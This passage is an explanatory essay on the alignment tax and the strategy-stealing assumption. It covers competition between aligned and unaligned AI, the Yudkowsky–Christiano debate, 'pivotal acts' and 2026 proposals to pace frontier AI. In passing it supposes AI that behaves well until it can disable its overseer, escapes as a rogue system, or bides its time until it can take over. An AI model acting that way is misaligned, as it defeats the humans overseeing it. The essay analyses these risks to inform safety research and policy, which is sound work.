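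Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. People organise against changes they dislike, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But strikes work because employers need workers, and AI would remove that need, so resistance would probably have to come before then.

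Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit reduces profit and people can gain by getting around it. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might preserve its citizens' power at home but have less influence abroad.

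### Costs that remain after technical alignment

Carlsmith suggests that worries like gradual disempowerment are most clearly understood as other kinds of tax, which remain after engineers have eliminated the usual alignment tax. Suppose two companies have equally capable aligned AI. One lets its AI decide immediately, while the other's directors want a day to think about each decision. The second company is slower because of what its directors value, so a better alignment method wouldn't make it faster.

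Spending on the present and scruples about making money fit this description well. People can lower these taxes only by changing what they do or by getting their competitors to take them on too. The description fits less well when AI serves an institution against the wishes of the people in it. Those people don't have an AI that is trying to do what they want, so Christiano's assumption doesn't apply to them.

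### Does competition keep shaping values?

Many alignment researchers expect competition to stop changing values once AI can preserve its goals. Unlike parents, who can't copy their values into their children, an AI can copy itself exactly. It could then adopt any competitor's strategy without giving up its original goals, so the values AI systems have at that point might determine the rest of the future.

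But an exact copy is no better than the original, so an AI that wants to keep up has to build better successors. Today's AI systems have no separate part that contains their goals and could be moved into a new design, so every redesign raises the alignment problem again. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their successors value can save the resources that others spend on preventing changes in values.

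Suppose each new version of an AI is 20% more productive than the last and takes nine months to build. A careful agent spends another three months checking that the new version shares its goals, and a reckless one doesn't. If the careful agent starts with 99 times as many resources, the reckless one catches up in about 76 years.

By then the reckless agent has built about 100 versions. If each kept 95% of the previous version's aims, less than 1% of the original aims would remain. An AI that wanted paperclips would therefore have to be careful too, and would have no advantage over equally careful humans. The danger comes from agents that don't mind what replaces them and from agents with "locust" values.

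One critic of the usual view sees a more than 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. The critic argues that competition would favour moderate stability, because agents that change too freely leave no successors like themselves, while those that guard their values too closely fall behind. The societies that controlled their members' beliefs most strictly have not become the most powerful, but this may be a poor guide to AI, which can inspect and copy minds in ways that no government can.

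If preserving goals turns out to take few resources, the loss from humans spending on other things could become permanent. People would also have to decide whether their own AI should preserve their present values or follow their descendants' changing values.

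## Should alignment research accept a higher cost?

Many of these handicaps have nothing to do with how engineers build AI. Even if aligned AI were as cheap and capable as any other, people would still have fragile bodies, rival governments and a desire for leisure. Several critics therefore doubt that researchers should insist on an alignment tax near zero. A method with a higher tax might be safer, and people could perhaps accept that tax if they had a lead over their rivals or an agreement with them.

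### Is the assumption too false to guide research?

One reader of *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* accepted Christiano's logic but thought humans clearly can't do everything unaligned AIs can, since a war or famine would hurt humans far more than AIs, and humans would be quarrelling among themselves throughout. The reader admired Christiano's list of ways the assumption could fail but drew the opposite conclusion, that the assumption is almost completely false and researchers should stop thinking about it.

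Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reacted similarly. Christiano's post persuaded him that the assumption is mostly false, because unaligned AI would have more influence than its resources suggest even in nearly ideal conditions. After the events of 2020, he doubted that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

Another reader objected to starting the argument from 99%. The reader estimated that, with today's technology, a hidden group with only 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of wiping out everyone else, so the starting shares are not very informative.

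Christiano called the assumption a plausible default that is useful for finding problems, and added that someone who found enough failures might stop using it as a default. A later defender said that people who bring up strategy-stealing usually want to know what breaks it in a particular case, and how badly. A critic complained that people often cite it as if it had been proved. Each is probably right about some of the people who use the assumption.

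How much the size of the alignment tax matters depends on which failures of the strategy-stealing assumption occur. If a hidden group can kill everyone with one engineered disease, it hardly matters whether the humans' AI is 2% or 20% slower than its rivals, and better disease detection would help more than an alignment method with a lower tax.

But if the other failures only slow humans down, an alignment tax slows them further. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of resources and doubles them every year, while humans multiply theirs by only 1.9 because they have scruples about how they make money. The AI catches up after about 90 years. If an alignment tax reduces human growth to 1.8-fold, it catches up after about 44. So the assumption being false is a reason to work on other problems too, but it doesn't show that a high tax is harmless.

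### Would a higher cost allow safer designs?

If aligned AI must stay competitive, researchers have to use whatever training methods produce the most capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone can make those methods safe without making the AI much less competitive. He gave his reasons in a 2018 exchange with Christiano about iterated amplification.

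He expected training to produce an AI that mostly does what people want but goes badly wrong on unusual inputs, as an image classifier can when someone changes a few pixels. A powerful AI would keep running into unusual inputs, because a plan that achieves something difficult rarely looks like an ordinary plan. Using a flawed AI to train the next one would pass on its flaws.

He also thought that deferring to people is an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared a deferential AI to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime. Such a mind could exist, but nearly everything else it learned about arithmetic would push it towards noticing that 51 is 3 times 17. Similarly, an AI that became smarter would keep finding reasons to stop deferring.

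Third, he did not believe that a complicated scheme in which AIs train smarter AIs would work within the first few attempts, with only six months of extra effort and no more than ten times the computing power of a careless competitor. He wrote that people who want an aeroplane learn aerodynamics instead of building birds and combining them into larger and larger platforms. The equivalent for AI would be to understand minds well enough to design a safe one directly. That could take far longer than training a neural network, so a strict limit on extra time would exclude it.

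Christiano answered that the scheme doesn't have to work the first time, because researchers can run many experiments on smaller systems whose failures do no lasting harm. It also doesn't have to reproduce human wishes exactly, as long as the AI stays well away from irreversible actions. He compared alignment to encryption. Writing a good encryption library takes a lot of work, but when computers get faster, people can keep their messages secure by running the same program with longer keys.

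Christiano, the leading advocate of a low alignment tax, put the chance that alignment will scale this easily at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it won't. He also took the possibility of a high tax seriously, saying that alignment might well need continual improvised work and that he was therefore very interested in institutions that would make such work feasible.

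Yudkowsky proposes instead that the first team with a sufficiently capable AI use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is destroying the world's AI chips, which he offers to show the scale of such an act, not as an actual plan. Byrnes similarly considered forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

An enormous alignment tax could be acceptable in an AI for this purpose, because it wouldn't need customers or have to keep up with rivals for decades. It could take a year to do what an unaligned AI could do in a month, as long as nobody else finished within that year.

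However, an AI that does only one job may still have to be extremely powerful, since governments would defend their chips. A commenter on the 2018 exchange pointed out that when an AI does something that big, its developers can't treat avoiding catastrophes as a separate, easier part of the task, because nearly every decision affects the risk. The team might get only one attempt. If the team succeeded, it would have taken control of the world's most important technology without anyone's consent, and rivals who saw this coming would have good reason to attack first.

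In 2022, Christiano argued that aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually, and he rejected the search for a single decisive act. He thought it could do this by improving alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. This avoids the need to seize power, but aligned AI must stay useful and competitive for years.

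### How competitive is competitive enough?

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, proposes a target between these two. People have solved the problem, on his definition, if they meet four conditions:

- They avoid losing control, meaning that AIs which seek power against the intentions of their users and designers don't end up running the world.
- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
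- They build superintelligent AI agents.
- They can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

He deliberately leaves out "fully competitive safety", a stricter standard under which people must be able to safely build ever more powerful AI, up to the most powerful possible, while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals. This standard is close to what Christiano wanted and requires an extremely low alignment tax.

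He keeps a weaker requirement, "adequately competitive safety", which means the tax must be low enough, given the actual competitors, that nobody loses control. His first condition already implies this, because it requires a method to avoid disaster, and a method can't do that if its tax is too high.

He stops there partly because almost everyone has an incentive to avoid losing control of AI. A reckless developer might become careful after seeing better evidence of the danger, or after getting a safety technique that makes it easier to be careful. The people who might build a paperclip-maximising AI can perhaps be persuaded in this way, even though the AI itself can't.

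His other reason is that the first safe superintelligence could help with the remaining problems. It could work on the safety of the next generation of AI, improve agreements between governments and help deal with careless developers. If it tried its hardest and still found no safe way to build anything more powerful, people working today wouldn't have found one either.

Carlsmith also wants to keep less ambitious goals available. People might get most of the benefits of superintelligent agents from AI that doesn't act on its own, from agents that care only about the short term, or from enhanced human minds. Or they might build superintelligent agents but trust them only with mathematical research. These options could be slower or more expensive, but he would give up some of the benefits if necessary to stay in control. A researcher who accepted only fully competitive methods would reject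 many of these options at the start.

The acceptable size of the tax depends heavily on how long the competition lasts. Suppose again that an unaligned AI starts with 1% of resources and doubles them every year, and that humans would be satisfied to keep 90%. The table shows the largest recurring tax that would still let them keep that share, measured as the proportion by which it reduces their annual growth.

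| Length of the competition | Slowest acceptable human growth per year | Largest affordable tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 76% |
| 10 years | 57% | 43% |
| 20 years | 77% | 23% |
| 50 years | 91% | 9% |

If a safe superintelligence could end the dangerous competition within five years, humans could accept an alignment tax that would ruin them over fifty years. This supports Carlsmith's view that early help matters more than permanent competitiveness.

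But it also shows why his standard is hard to use when choosing what to research. Nobody knows how long the competition will last or how careful the competitors will be. Christiano aimed for a tax near zero partly because researchers can easily persuade themselves that a moderate one will do, and a standard of "adequate" allows the same wishful thinking.

Carlsmith accepts that solving the alignment problem as he defines it may not be enough under constant competitive pressure. A developer might succeed after a rogue AI has already escaped, or have too little power relative to less cautious developers to make a difference.

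### What can a lead pay for?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can accept some delay without falling behind. If its closest rival is six months behind, the developer can stop improving its AI and work on safety for up to six months before the rival catches up. If it instead slows to half speed, the lead lasts twelve months, enough for six months' worth of progress and six months' worth of safety work.

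The budget shrinks if the rival learns from the leader or speeds up, and grows if a rule slows the rival down:

| What the rival does | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|
| Continues at its usual speed | 6 months |
| Saves two months by copying the leader's methods | 4 months |
| Works 1.5 times as fast | 4 months |
| Copies the methods and works 1.5 times as fast | 2.7 months |
| Obeys a rule that halves its speed | 12 months |

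A developer can also use its lead only once. If it uses five months of a six-month lead on one generation of AI, it has one month left for the next. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may have delayed a better model by about a month, which would be a sixth of that lead.

Only work that delays the AI counts against this budget. ARC was willing to accept an alignment tax of 100% on training for an algorithm that explains each network. If training takes three months and the algorithm then runs for another three, each generation is delayed by three months, so a six-month lead lasts for two generations. If the algorithm runs on a second set of chips during training, it costs money but adds hardly any delay.

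Getting a lead can make the problem worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a company at the front can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, and notes that a company can set a good example from second place. If a developer gains three months on its rivals but causes everyone to reach dangerous AI a year earlier, it has less time overall despite its lead.

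### Can people agree to pay?

If making the strategy-stealing assumption true proved too hard or not worthwhile, Dai's alternatives were an overwhelming lead or coordination between governments. Governments could also make a high alignment tax workable by imposing it on everyone.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano estimated how much AI developers would spend on alignment without such a rule. He expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked. At 50%, developers would spend as much on alignment as on everything else combined.

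He also expected developers to accept some delay. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he guessed that concern about them would slow AI by three to six months. In a typical case where the outlook was grim, he expected a delay of one to two years. He thought political and institutional obstacles would make a longer delay hard to achieve.

Alfour expected only 1% to 5% of investment to go to alignment, and more fundamentally doubted whether spending more would help, because funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad, or from public relations, and researchers get little clear feedback on abstract problems. If Alfour is right, accepting a higher alignment tax would give researchers more time, but nobody knows how to use it. Christiano thought feedback was easier to get. For example, if a method depends on understanding the inside of a model, researchers can test whether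 they understand today's models before any of them is dangerous.

They also disagreed about what would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano thought a convincing laboratory demonstration would, such as an AI that behaved well until it was clever enough to disable its overseer, and then did so on its first attempt. Alfour doubted that companies would find laboratory results compelling, and expected a real AI to wait until it could win.

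By 2026, developers were asking for limits without having seen an attempted takeover. In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about that summer. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

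Amodei's November essay made the request more specific. He still rejected a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He proposed legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer with a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the period much longer.

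The proposal would delay AI progress less than it might appear to. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated its effects with a model of AI progress, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. The median delay to the point when AI could fully automate AI research was about two months, and the median delay to the point when it could do nearly all white-collar work was about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Developers could presumably keep working with their older models while they waited.

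Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day wait on its own. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates that the two delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Postponing the start of one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These voluntary delays are much shorter than the three to six months Christiano predicted for subtle risks, although a law could still bring the total into that range.

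A rule that binds every developer leaves their order unchanged, so none of them has to give up a lead to obey it. But if the rule binds only some developers, the delay shortens their lead over the rest. Suppose American companies were 6 months ahead of Chinese ones, and only the American companies had to wait. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would cut their lead to between 1 and 2.5 months.

Amodei and Mowshowitz think the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The two sides disagree more about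 how much safety work remains than about the size of the lead.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules in their own interest, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Some of Amodei's proposals could favour large companies. A $50 million audit, for example, would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $500 million one. The waiting period could have the opposite effect if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because companies close behind wouldn't have to wait.

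Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Because he objects to companies setting the pace, his argument supports an independent regulator and doesn't count against slowing down.

### Why aim for a low tax anyway?

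A government might sign an agreement and then cheat, or the agreement might leave out the developer who matters most, such as a small group training a dangerous AI in secret. An alignment method that keeps AI competitive would still protect people in these cases, at least from having weaker AI than their rivals.

A cheap method also makes agreements easier to enforce. Suppose a company can make an extra $300 million by skipping its safety work, and inspectors catch one cheat in five. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the fine has to be more than $1.5 billion. If better research reduces the gain from cheating to $20 million, a fine of just over $100 million is enough, and governments might agree to that even if they can't agree to the larger one.

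A lower alignment tax also makes a lead last longer. If a method delays each generation of AI by one month instead of three, a six-month lead lasts for six generations instead of two. Even a team that planned a single decisive step would have a better chance of finishing first with a lower tax. Reducing the tax therefore helps under every policy, whereas a method with a high tax helps only if someone finds a way to absorb it.

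That is a good argument for trying to make alignment cheaper, but a weaker one for refusing to study expensive methods. Suppose governments agree to a two-year pause after a frightening accident. If researchers spent the previous decade rejecting every method with a tax above 1%, they may have nothing ready to use. A safe method that doubled the cost of AI would be valuable then, and engineers might later make it cheaper, as they often do with new technology.

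Researchers also don't know in advance which methods will become competitive. In his own research, Christiano rejects a proposal as soon as someone can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive. That is useful for a small group looking for a method that works in every case. If the whole field worked that way, it would be relying on a search that Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of success, when a less competitive method might have been enough under the conditions that actually arise.
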